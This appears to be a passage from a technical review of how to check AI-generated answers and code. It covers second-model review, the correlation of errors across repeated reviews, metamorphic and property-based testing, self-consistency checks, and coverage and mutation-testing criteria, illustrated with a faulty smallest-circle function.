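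Song lists several weaknesses in the experiment. An automatic procedure matched findings to errors partly by looking for Korean keywords, but many of the original model's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors that model found. The original model's three sets of reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and Song could not check their records against the raw output. The results support trying a second model, but give little indication of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

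*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared small models reviewing their own answers with a more capable model reviewing them, and kept everything else the same. The small models answered each mathematics or science problem four times. If the answers differed, the reviewer judged them, and a fixed rule chose one based on its verdicts. When the small models reviewed their own answers, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 points lower than with a simple majority vote. Accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with the vote when the more capable model was the reviewer. The small models judged their own solutions sound about ten times as often as the more capable model did. Because the second reviewer was both independent and more capable, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence.

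### Shared errors across model families

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured independence more directly. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and counted false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted. If the models have false acceptance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

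false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

As with separately written programs, one term covers independent errors and another covers dependence between errors. Pairing models from different families reduced only the dependence term, and too little to matter much. The table shows results for two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity.

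| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

A calculation shows why a lower correlation makes so little difference. If two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims and their correlation is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second reviewer that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. In the experiment, two of the families contained a single, less accurate model, which cancelled some of the benefit of mixing families. But even without those two families, the improvement was at most about one point.

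False agreement varied much more than this between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. The choice of models therefore matters more than whether they come from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues also found that disagreement with the second model exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's answers, and the family comparison used probes instead of written verdicts, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary reviews.

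A second model can help check a model's answers without being more capable, at least on some tasks. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one small model read another's answer and measured how improbable the words were under the reading model's predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The size of the accuracy gap between the two models made no clear difference. On a trivia test, however, the answering model's own uncertainty sometimes worked as well as the second model's measure. Asking the second model directly whether an answer was right was much less informative than measuring how improbable the words were.

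### What another review adds

Suppose a model reviews an answer several times, each time in a fresh context, and accepts it only if every review passes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out how much confidence this should give. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a single review. For example, α might be 0.05 for a mistyped sign and 0.9 for the wrong circle. If reviews of the same answer are independent, a wrong answer passes all *k* reviews with probability α^*k*.

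Someone who doesn't know which error an answer contains has to average over all the errors that the model makes, so a wrong answer passes *k* reviews with probability E[α^*k*]. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before any review, and assume for now that right answers always pass. Out of all answers, *p* are right and pass, and (1 − *p*)E[α^*k*] are wrong and pass. The reliability of an accepted answer is therefore

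*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)E[α^*k*])

If every error had the same α, then E[α^*k*] would equal α^*k*, and the number of surviving errors would fall very quickly. When α varies, the first review mostly removes the errors that are easy to catch. The remaining errors are harder to catch, so the next review misses a larger share of them.

Han measures this variation by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)), where ᾱ is the average of α. The table uses ᾱ = 0.3, a correlation of 0.3, *p* = 0.5 and an assumed beta distribution for α, from a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1.

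| Number of reviews | Share of remaining errors that pass the latest review | Reliability | Reliability if every error had α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.999% |

Of 1,000 wrong answers, about 49 pass five reviews, but only about two would if the reviews were independent. The tenth review catches only 14% of the errors that remain.

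Reliability can also have a ceiling below 100%, because some errors may pass every review. For example, if the model always approves the circle through three points as the smallest circle, every review of that function will pass. If 10% of a model's errors pass every review, E[α^*k*] can never fall below 0.1. With *p* = 0.5, the reliability then can't exceed 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%, however many reviews the answer passes.

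Most of the benefit may come from the first review, even if every error has some chance of being caught. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the 200 wrong ones contained 160 slips, each with a 5% chance of passing a review, and 40 misunderstandings, each with a 95% chance. If all the right outputs pass, one review leaves 46 errors among 846 accepted outputs, which raises reliability from 80% to 94.6%. Four more reviews raise it only to 96.3%, because they remove almost all the remaining slips but leave about 31 misunderstandings.

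### When more reviews make things worse

Real reviewers also reject some right answers. If β is the probability that a particular right answer passes a review, the formula becomes

*p* E[β^*k*] / (*p* E[β^*k*] + (1 − *p*)E[α^*k*])

Each additional review now removes right answers as well as wrong ones, so it helps only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass than the remaining wrong ones. In one of Han's examples, right answers pass 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30%. Reliability rises from 69.0% after one review to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty.

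Reliability declines because the errors that survive repeated review are the ones that nearly always pass, while few right answers in this example pass nearly every time. A reviewer that keeps finding new reasons to object will eventually reject most right answers, and the answers it still accepts will increasingly be errors it can't detect. Twenty reviews are therefore not necessarily better than one, even if the first one helps. If every error had the same 30% chance of passing each review, and every right answer the same 67% chance, reliability would have kept rising towards 100%.

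### Measuring the correlation

Two reviews of each known error are enough to estimate the correlation. First, someone collects wrong answers that the model gave to tasks with reliable reference answers. The model then reviews each one twice, in separate fresh contexts. Let *m*₁ be the share of verdicts that pass and *m*₂ the share of errors that pass both times. The estimated correlation is

(*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁))

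Suppose 1,000 known errors are each reviewed twice, 30% of the verdicts are passes, and 153 of the errors pass both times. The correlation between the two verdicts is (0.153 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.3. An error that passes the first review therefore has a 51% chance of passing the second, compared with 30% if the correlation were 0. If the correlation were 1, the second review would pass every error that the first had passed, so it would catch no additional errors.

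When Han tried this on 4,000 simulated errors with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.27, and three or more gave estimates very close to the true value. Han has not yet reported a measurement on a real model. The paper cites Tsui's 64.5% figure as evidence that models miss their own errors, but the errors in Tsui's study were inserted, so the figure can't replace such a measurement.

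A ceiling is much harder to detect. In another simulation, Han compared a reviewer that always passed 10% of errors with one that gave the same share of errors a 97% chance of passing each review. The first reviewer has a ceiling of 91%, while the second has none. Han could hardly distinguish them with five verdicts per error and needed fifty to see a clear difference. This matters little to someone planning only a few reviews, because an error with a 97% chance of passing still gets through five reviews 86% of the time.

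The known errors have to be the model's own, since planted mistakes could make both the average α and the ceiling look better than they are. The reviews also have to be separate samples. Repeating a review adds little information about the answer if the model's settings make it give the same verdict every time, or if the model can see its first review when it does the second.

The same set of errors can help in choosing a second reviewer. Each candidate reviews the errors that the first model passed, along with some right answers to check that it doesn't reject everything. The share of those errors that the candidate also passes reflects both its accuracy and its tendency to make the same mistakes as the first model, so there is no need to assume that a model from another family will be more independent.

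## Checking that answers agree with each other

A reviewer has to judge whether an answer is right, but a script can sometimes expose an error without that judgement by comparing answers that should be consistent. Suppose a program gives the shortest distance from A to B as 12 km and from B to A as 15 km, on a map where every road runs both ways. At least one figure is wrong, and a script can detect this without the true distance.

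### Metamorphic relations

T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this kind of test in 1998 and named it metamorphic testing. The standard example is a program that computes sines. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016), the program outputs −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say offhand whether that is correct, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can also run the program on π − 12 and compare the results. Here 12 is the source input, and π − 12 is the follow-up input derived from it.

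In general, a metamorphic relation for a function f is a relation among two or more inputs and their outputs. For two inputs, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(x₁, x₂, f(x₁), f(x₂))

The input relation Rᵢ is the rule for deriving the follow-up input, and the output relation Rₒ is the condition the outputs must then meet. For the sine, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The output relation doesn't have to be an equality. For example, adding a word to a search query should never increase the number of results.

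A metamorphic relation is a derived oracle that, unlike an ordinary assertion, compares at least two runs of the program. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a single relation can check the outputs for any number of generated inputs, even if none of the right answers are known.

Every correct program satisfies a valid relation, but some wrong programs do too. A violation larger than rounding error therefore proves that the program is faulty, though not which output is wrong. Agreement proves only that the outputs satisfy the relation on the inputs tested, so they may still be wrong. For example, a program that returns cos x by mistake fails the test sin x = sin(π − x), because it gives about 0.84 for 12 and −0.84 for π − 12. But a program that returns −sin x passes on every input, and so does one that always returns zero.

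### Relations for the smallest circle

The smallest circle around three points satisfies many relations. Its radius stays the same if all three points shift or rotate together, or if the caller lists them in a different order. Doubling every coordinate doubles the radius.

The faulty function, which computes the circle through all three points, passes all of these tests. That circle moves, turns and grows with the points in the same way as the smallest circle that contains them, so more tests of this kind would not expose the fault. For the flat triangle (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the function returns 13, and for the doubled triangle (0,0), (20,0) and (10,2), it returns 26. The second answer is exactly twice the first, but both are wrong.

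A different relation exposes the fault. If one point moves to a new position inside the original triangle, the smallest circle can't get larger, because the old circle contains the whole triangle and so still contains all three points. For example, the source input could be (0,0), (10,0) and (5,2), with the third point then moved inward to (5,1). A correct function returns a radius of 5 both times. The faulty one returns 7.25 and then 13, which violates the relation, so the tester can tell that the function is wrong without knowing the right answer.

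The choice of input still matters. With the third point at (5, *h*), the faulty function returns (25 + *h*²)/(2*h*), which falls as *h* decreases to 5 and rises as *h* decreases further. Moving the point from (5, 8) to (5, 7) lowers the output from 5.56 to 5.29, so the faulty function passes the check.

Other faults break other relations. A function that returned half the distance between the first two points would pass the inward test on the flat triangle, since those two points don't move. It would fail a test that reordered the points as (0,0), (5,1), (10,0), because its answer would change from 5 to about 2.5. A relation can reveal a fault only if the fault breaks it, so the tester needs some idea of what might have gone wrong.

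This is a problem for self-checking. The symmetries are the easiest relations to think of because they hold for almost any geometric measurement, so a model can't use them to tell one circle from another. A model could get the inward relation from the words "smallest circle containing the points" without thinking about a formula. But if it holds the misconception and tests the relation on the circle it has in mind, the relation will look false.

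The model might even propose a relation that holds only for the wrong circle, for example that moving one point along the returned circle leaves the radius unchanged. When (5,1) moves to (5,−25), on the far side of the circle of radius 13, the faulty function passes the check because it returns 13 both times, while a correct function fails because it returns 5 and then 13.

### Relations taken from the code and from the task

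An experiment in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows most clearly how much the source of a relation matters. Its programs solve planning problems, such as how many vans to hire to keep costs lowest. A language model turns a written description into a list of constraints and a quantity to minimise or maximise, and standard software then finds the best plan.

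Li and Hai proved a set of relations that any correct translation must satisfy. For instance, having more of a limited resource can't make the best plan worse, and if two products are interchangeable, swapping all their figures can't change the best plan's value. They then made thousands of copies of 326 correct programs, putting one error in each copy. When the relations came from a trusted formulation of each problem, the tests flagged none of the correct programs and caught 56.1% of errors of the main kinds.

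Li and Hai had predicted the pattern of misses. If a program multiplies one figure by ten, as someone might after confusing two units, its output still moves in the right direction when that figure changes. Relations that vary one figure at a time therefore almost never catch this error, for much the same reason that the symmetries miss the wrong circle. The tests caught it in 38.8% of cases, nearly always through the swap relation, which compares how the program treats two products.

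Li and Hai also ran the tests with relations based on the program under test instead of the trusted formulation. For one group of missing constraints, the trusted formulation had guaranteed detection, and tests based on it had caught all 270. Tests based on the program caught none, because a constraint missing from the program was also missing from the list of things to test. The tests still caught every program that minimised when it should have maximised, because they took the direction from a separate statement of the problem.

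A model that reads the task description avoids this trap, but it can misread the description. In a further trial, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled each figure in a problem as a capacity, a cost and so on, and the relations followed from the labels. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 programs whose final value was right. About 23% of the flagged programs were defective and had reached the right value by luck. The other 77% were flagged because the model's labels were wrong, although the mathematics behind the relations was sound.

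### How often model-written relations are wrong

A relation between answers can sound right but be false. Li and Hai compared their tests with an earlier rule that a drastic change in a capacity should noticeably change the value of the best plan. The rule fails whenever another limit constrains the plan more, and it flagged 54.9% of the correct programs as wrong.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that because language models also write these relations, the hard part of metamorphic testing may shift from finding relations to validating them. Two studies from 2026 indicate the rough scale of this problem.

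Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, had three models write metamorphic relations for ten widely used software libraries. Two of the researchers checked the 3,318 distinct relations by hand and kept the 2,685 (81%) that both considered applicable. Before duplicates were removed, the applicable share ranged from 71% for GLM-4-Plus to 83% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The choice of prompt made little difference. The share was 77% when the prompt asked the model to criticise its own relations and 76% with a plain request.

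Turning a good relation into working test code was harder. Only about half of the 12,351 test programs the models wrote were usable. Most of the rejected ones compiled but reported failures in more than 0.01% of runs, which the researchers took as a sign of a faulty test. This rule is reasonable for mature libraries, but on new code it would discard tests that expose real faults, as the tools that keep only passing tests do.

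Xu and colleagues asked four models to write metamorphic tests for 100 Java methods. With direct prompting, 11–21% of the tests that ran failed on the latest version of the code. The researchers presumed that version correct, so they counted these failures as false alarms. Their method instead gives the model pairs of related functions, such as an encryption function and a decryption function, where decrypting an encrypted text should return the original. It also runs each test on deliberately damaged copies of the code and drops any test that passes more often on a damaged copy than on the original. With this method, the share of false alarms fell to 5.5–14%, and the tests found 22 of 50 real bugs.

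One of the invalid relations in that study was that encrypting with a chosen alphabet gives the same result as encrypting without one, which is true only if the chosen alphabet is the default. A valid relation can also miss a fault. If the encryption and decryption functions both ignored the user's key and used the same built-in one, decrypting an encrypted text would still return the original.

If some relations are invalid, a violation is weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, 15% of the relations are invalid and reject correct programs, and the tests reject half of the incorrect programs. Then 120 correct programs and 100 incorrect ones fail, so a failure is more likely to be a false alarm than a real error.

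### Property-based tests

Metamorphic relations belong to a wider family of checks called property-based tests. A property-based test checks, on many generated inputs, a property that should hold for every valid input. The property can concern a single output. For example, the circle's radius must be at least half the largest distance between two points. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation*, favour properties for checking model-written code because the model doesn't have to predict exact outputs, which it often gets wrong.

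In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues applied model-written property tests to programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Of the programs that had passed the unit tests in two standard benchmarks, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property test. On one of the benchmarks, MBPP+, some programs had passed a second, private set of tests, and 3.6% to 7.4% of those failed a property test. Some failures may be due to invalid properties, so these figures are not error rates.

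A manual audit traced 26% of the failures to bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A property that a model derives from the task description can reveal such bugs because it doesn't depend on those solutions.

The failure rates remained similar when Holloway and colleagues had the models test each other's programs as well as their own. This seems to conflict with the result for missing constraints, where relations based on the program caught nothing. The likely reason is that a model can derive a property from the task description even when it also wrote the program. The benchmark tasks are also short and fairly clear, so a model is less likely to misread one in a way that affects both the program and the property.

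A property can be valid but too weak to catch many errors. For the circle, "the radius is never negative" is true but useless. Li, Liu and colleagues found in *Beyond Superficial Tests* that models readily write weak properties like this, which give a false sense of security. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) tested the older models StarCoder and CodeLlama and found that the extracted properties missed 9–13% of the constraints in the tasks.

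Model-written properties can find bugs in established software. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran them on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated other people's reports, filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. The models weren't testing their own work, so the study doesn't measure how well they would find their own mistakes.

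### Agreement between repeated samples

Asking a model the same question again is a metamorphic test of the model itself. The follow-up input is that repeated question, and the output relation is that the answers should match. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) works out what this test can prove when the answers are programs.

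They define a model's error on a task as the probability that a program it writes gives a wrong output on a randomly generated input. Its incoherence is the probability that two programs, sampled independently, give different outputs on such an input. The two quantities obey

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most twice the probability that a single program is wrong. So if two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's error is at least 10%.

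If a task has exactly one right output for each input, a model that never errs on it never disagrees with itself, so in this sense checking for disagreement has no false positives. But if a task doesn't specify the order of a list, for example, two correct programs may return it in different orders.

The bound gives a minimum error but no maximum. Suppose a model confuses the two circles in a fraction θ of its attempts. On the flat triangle, two of its programs disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is 9.5% whether θ is 5% or 95%. In both cases the bound guarantees an error of at least 4.75%, which is close to the true error in the first case and far below it in the second. If the model makes the mistake every time, its programs always agree, so the incoherence is zero.

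Valentin and colleagues measured both quantities for 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, using ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Of the tasks where a model made any errors, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. When the programs showed no disagreement, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, down from 30%, and 5% on HumanEval, down from 11%.

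More samples help, but less and less. The table gives the share of tasks with errors on which GPT-4o's programs disagreed.

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Going from 10 programs to 50 raised the cost for MBPP from about $9 to $44. A higher temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, also raised detection on MBPP, from 54% at 0.2 to about 80% at 1.0. Part of that gain may come from the added randomness producing more occasional slips, which disagreement catches best, rather than from better detection of the errors the model was already making.

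Unanimous errors may make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls them self-consistent errors and found that their frequency stays stable or even rises in larger models, while the frequency of inconsistent errors falls. All four types of error detector in the study had trouble detecting them. The errors often differed between models, so a second model is useful for catching them, though less so the more the two models' errors are correlated.

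### Repeating easy questions

More recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would be right all sixteen times if it tried each of a family's four questions four times, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question can expose these mixed results. If a model always gets a question wrong, asking again won't produce the right answer, though the wrong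 answers may still differ from each other.

The last column below gives the probability, based on the published scores, that three more tries will all be wrong after a wrong first answer.

| Model | Wrong on one try | Wrong on all of four tries | Persistence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | about 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
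| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

The most accurate model makes few errors, but when it gets a question wrong, asking again almost never produces the right answer. More accurate models tend to have more persistent errors, although GPT-6.2 Sol is nearly as accurate as the top model and its errors persist much less. Even the weakest model repeats its failures more than half the time.

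### Changing the question

Rewording a question might reveal an error that repeating it doesn't. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024), GPT-4 wrote programs from several paraphrases of each HumanEval task, and a script compared their outputs. This caught 75% of the incorrect programs and wrongly flagged 8.6% of the correct ones. Passing the check therefore multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.914/0.25, or about 3.7, which would raise an 80% chance of being correct to 94%. HumanEval's tasks are short and well known, so these results may not hold for harder tasks.

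Paraphrasing the question helps if the wording caused the mistake. Asking for the "tightest enclosing circle" might stop a model from giving the circle through three points instead. But if the model confuses the two circles however the question is worded, its answers will agree but still be wrong. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the question's meaning, in which case the answers should differ.

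Kelly and colleagues went further than paraphrasing. The variants in each family of four questions also change names, layouts or details in a picture, so the right answer may change while the skill and difficulty stay the same. For a given model, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the twelve best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A model that always miscounts one picture will therefore often count a very similar picture correctly.

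But different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. A second model would probably also get a question like that wrong, and the first model would probably do better on a slightly different question. The researchers had selected questions that made earlier models fail, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, so the pattern may be weaker in code or mathematics.

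Comparing a model's answers to two variants of a question can serve as a check without an answer key only if we know how the right answers are related. Adding one mug to a picture should raise the count of mugs by one. Sometimes the answers should differ, as when someone changes the key condition in a famous riddle. A model that gives the textbook answer to both the original and the altered riddle would pass a test that only checks for agreement. In 8% of the wrong answers, the models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

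## How to tell whether a set of tests is good enough

A script can generate any number of tests, so someone has to decide when to stop. A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding this, such as "run every line of the program at least once". *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines it as a function C(p, s, t) of the program p, the specification s and the set of test inputs t. C can be a stopping rule, which is true or false, or a measure of thoroughness, which is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of lines that the tests ran.

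The function doesn't include the expected results, so a set of tests can count as fully adequate even if every expected result in it is wrong.

### An ideal set of tests

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), looked for an ideal set of tests, one that a program can pass only if it has no errors. They proposed two requirements for a criterion:

- It is reliable if a program that passes one adequate set of tests passes every adequate set.
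- It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one adequate set reveals it.

Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and a program passes one adequate set of tests. Because the criterion is reliable, the program passes all the other adequate sets too. If the program had an error, it would fail at least one of them, because the criterion is valid. The program therefore has no errors, provided that the expected results are right.

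For the faulty circle function, the criterion "any three acute triangles" is reliable but not valid, because the function passes every such set. "Any three triangles" is valid but not reliable, because only some of the sets include an obtuse triangle (one with an angle over 90°). Zhu and colleagues cite a 1980 result that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, no adequate set reveals the program's error, so the program passes them all and the criterion is reliable.

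It is hard for a set of tests to have both properties. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion can guarantee both for every program, and researchers turned to practical approximations.

### Coverage

The most common approximations measure how much of the code the tests run. Statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, is the share of statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage also requires each decision to go both ways, so it can reveal that no test skipped an optional step. Path coverage requires the tests to follow every route through the program, which is usually impossible if the program has loops. Goodenough and Gerhart had already given examples in which testing every statement, condition or path was not enough.

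Tests can't detect a fault in code they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is harder to interpret, because larger sets of tests tend both to cover more code and to find more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness when they ignored the number of tests, but typically a low to moderate one when they controlled for it. In a 2021 post on the paper, the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory concluded that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

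Gopinath, Jensen and Groce reached a more favourable result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They noted that developers usually judge a single set of tests rather than compare several for the same program. Across a large number of open-source projects, statement coverage predicted effectiveness better than branch or path coverage. Both studies used artificial faults to measure effectiveness, so neither is direct evidence of how well coverage predicts the detection of real faults.

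### Mutation testing

Those artificial faults come from mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different output on it than on the original program. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. No algorithm can identify all such mutants, and people often have to examine the surviving mutants by hand. In experiments that Zhu and colleagues cite, 8.8% of mutants were equivalent on average.

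Mutation testing can reveal gaps that coverage doesn't. The faulty circle function multiplies the lengths of the triangle's three sides and divides by four times its area. Suppose the only test uses the acute triangle (0,0), (8,0) and (4,8), for which the correct radius is 5. This test runs every line and kills a mutant that divides by five times the area and so returns 4. But two of the triangle's sides are equally long, so a mutant that uses one of them twice and ignores the other still returns 5. Because this mutant survives, the tester knows to add a triangle with three different side lengths, such as (0,0), (4,0) and (1,3).

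A high mutation score is evidence about real faults only under two assumptions. One is the coupling effect, which means that tests that detect simple faults will usually detect complex ones too. Zhu and colleagues cite some support from Jeff Offutt, who found that tests designed to kill mutants with one change were also very good at killing mutants with two. But they consider the relationship with more complex faults unclear.

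The other assumption is that the programmer is competent, so an incorrect program is close to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues describe such a programmer in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* as having "a good understanding of the task to be performed".

If one of the mutants is a correct program, passing a set of tests that kills every non-equivalent mutant is very strong evidence that the original program is correct. Suppose the original is wrong. The correct mutant then differs from it on some input, and the tests must include such an input to kill that mutant. If the expected result for that input is right, the original fails the test. So if the original passes every test, it must be correct. This argument doesn't work if none of the mutants is correct.

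In error seeding, an older technique with a related weakness, a tester plants known faults and uses the share that the tests find to estimate how many real faults remain. If the tests find 16 of 20 planted faults and 8 real ones, the estimate is 8/0.8, or 10 real faults in total, with 2 still hidden. Zhu and colleagues warn that planted faults are generally much easier to find than real ones, so the estimate is probably too low.

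### The missing obtuse case

No small change to the faulty circle function makes it correct. A correct version has to find the longest side, check whether the opposite angle exceeds 90°, and return half that side's length if it does. Mutation tools mostly alter or delete existing code, so they won't add this missing case.

Tests on acute triangles alone can therefore give an excellent score even though the function is wrong for every obtuse triangle. A test on one acute triangle runs every line, and the function has no branches. Tests on a few more can kill nearly all the mutants, because a change to the formula that affects obtuse triangles will almost always affect some acute ones too.

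Testing the flat triangle (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) would expose the fault, but neither criterion gives a tester any reason to add it. Coverage is already 100%, and mutation testing compares each mutant with the faulty original, so it treats the original's answer of 13 as correct.

Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example from ordinary software of tests that reach 100% coverage but miss a bug. A function can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error, but the code that calls it checks only for a fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests of success and of a fatal error run all the code without exposing the bug. A test of a recoverable error exposes it, even though that test runs no new code.

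*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) divides errors like these into coding, design and requirements omissions. In the circle example, if the programmer planned for obtuse triangles but forgot to write the check, the programmer made a coding omission. If the plan never included obtuse triangles, the omission is in the design. If the request didn't specify the smallest circle, the omission is in the requirements, and the programmer might have to ask the user to discover it.

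A model that misunderstood the task by confusing the two circles violates the competent-programmer assumption. So a high mutation score is weak evidence that the tests would catch the errors most likely to survive a self-check.

### Criteria from the specification

A tester can instead measure how much of the specification the tests cover. Zhu and colleagues describe criteria that split a formal specification into its basic conditions and require tests for the possible combinations.

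For the smallest circle, the specification requires each of the three points to be at most one radius from the centre. Each condition can hold in two ways, with the point on the circle or inside it. If the points are all different, the smallest circle passes through either all three or exactly two of them. That leaves four combinations, one with all three points on the circle and three with a different point inside. Acute triangles cover only the first. Meeting the criterion takes three more tests, each with an obtuse triangle or three points on a line. Any of these tests would expose the fault if its expected result were correct.

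This works only if the tester knows which combinations are possible. Suppose the faulty function also returned the centre, and a model used the function's own circles to measure coverage. Every circle would pass through all three points, so the other combinations would never appear, whatever inputs the model tried. Someone who understood the task would take this as a sign of a fault, but a model that shared the misconception behind the code could decide that those combinations are impossible and exclude them.

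Criteria based on the specification also miss special cases in the code. If the programmer had added a separate formula for very large coordinates, a tester working only from the specification would have no reason to test it. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend using both the specification and the program.

### Criteria that include the oracle

Staats and colleagues add the oracle, the means of checking test results, to the definition, so that a criterion applies to the tests and the oracle together. In their version of mutation testing, a mutant counts as detected only if the oracle rejects its behaviour on at least one test, so a test that runs the code and checks nothing detects no mutants.

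The choice of oracle can matter more than the number of tests. In one example, a faulty program reads a number from −49 to 50 at each step, but the error can't reach the output until the second step. An oracle that checks only the output misses the fault in all 100 possible one-step tests. If it also checks an internal variable, the same tests are certain to reveal it. A single random two-step test has a 99% chance of revealing the fault from the output alone.

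The circle function shows the difference on a smaller scale. For the triangle (0,0), (4,0) and (1,3), the correct radius is about 2.24. A mutant that replaces the side of length 4 with a second copy of the longest side returns 2.37. A test that expects the exact radius rejects this mutant, but the bounds from Jung's theorem accept it because they allow anything from 2.12 to 2.45. Ordinary mutation testing would count the mutant as killed because its output differs from the original function's, even if the bounds were the only check.

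Including the oracle reveals checks that are too weak, but not checks that are precise but wrong. A test that wrongly expects 13 for the flat triangle passes on the faulty function and fails on a mutant that returns 10.4 because it divides by five times the area. The test therefore gets as much credit as one with a correct expected result.

A model can use mutants to improve its own tests, and *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* cites two test-generation methods that do this, from 2024 and 2026. Surviving mutants give the model information that doesn't depend on its own judgement of how thorough the tests are. But if the model takes expected results from faulty code, raising the mutation score will make the tests enforce the faulty behaviour more strictly.

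### Results on model-written code

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, from September 2026, also measured how well the usual criteria work when models write both the code and the tests. Five models produced 73,785 faulty programs. Most of the faults were easy to find, and the researchers excluded 43,272 programs that gave a wrong result on at least a quarter of the available tests. From the rest, they kept the hardest fault to find for each model and task, 6,066 in all.

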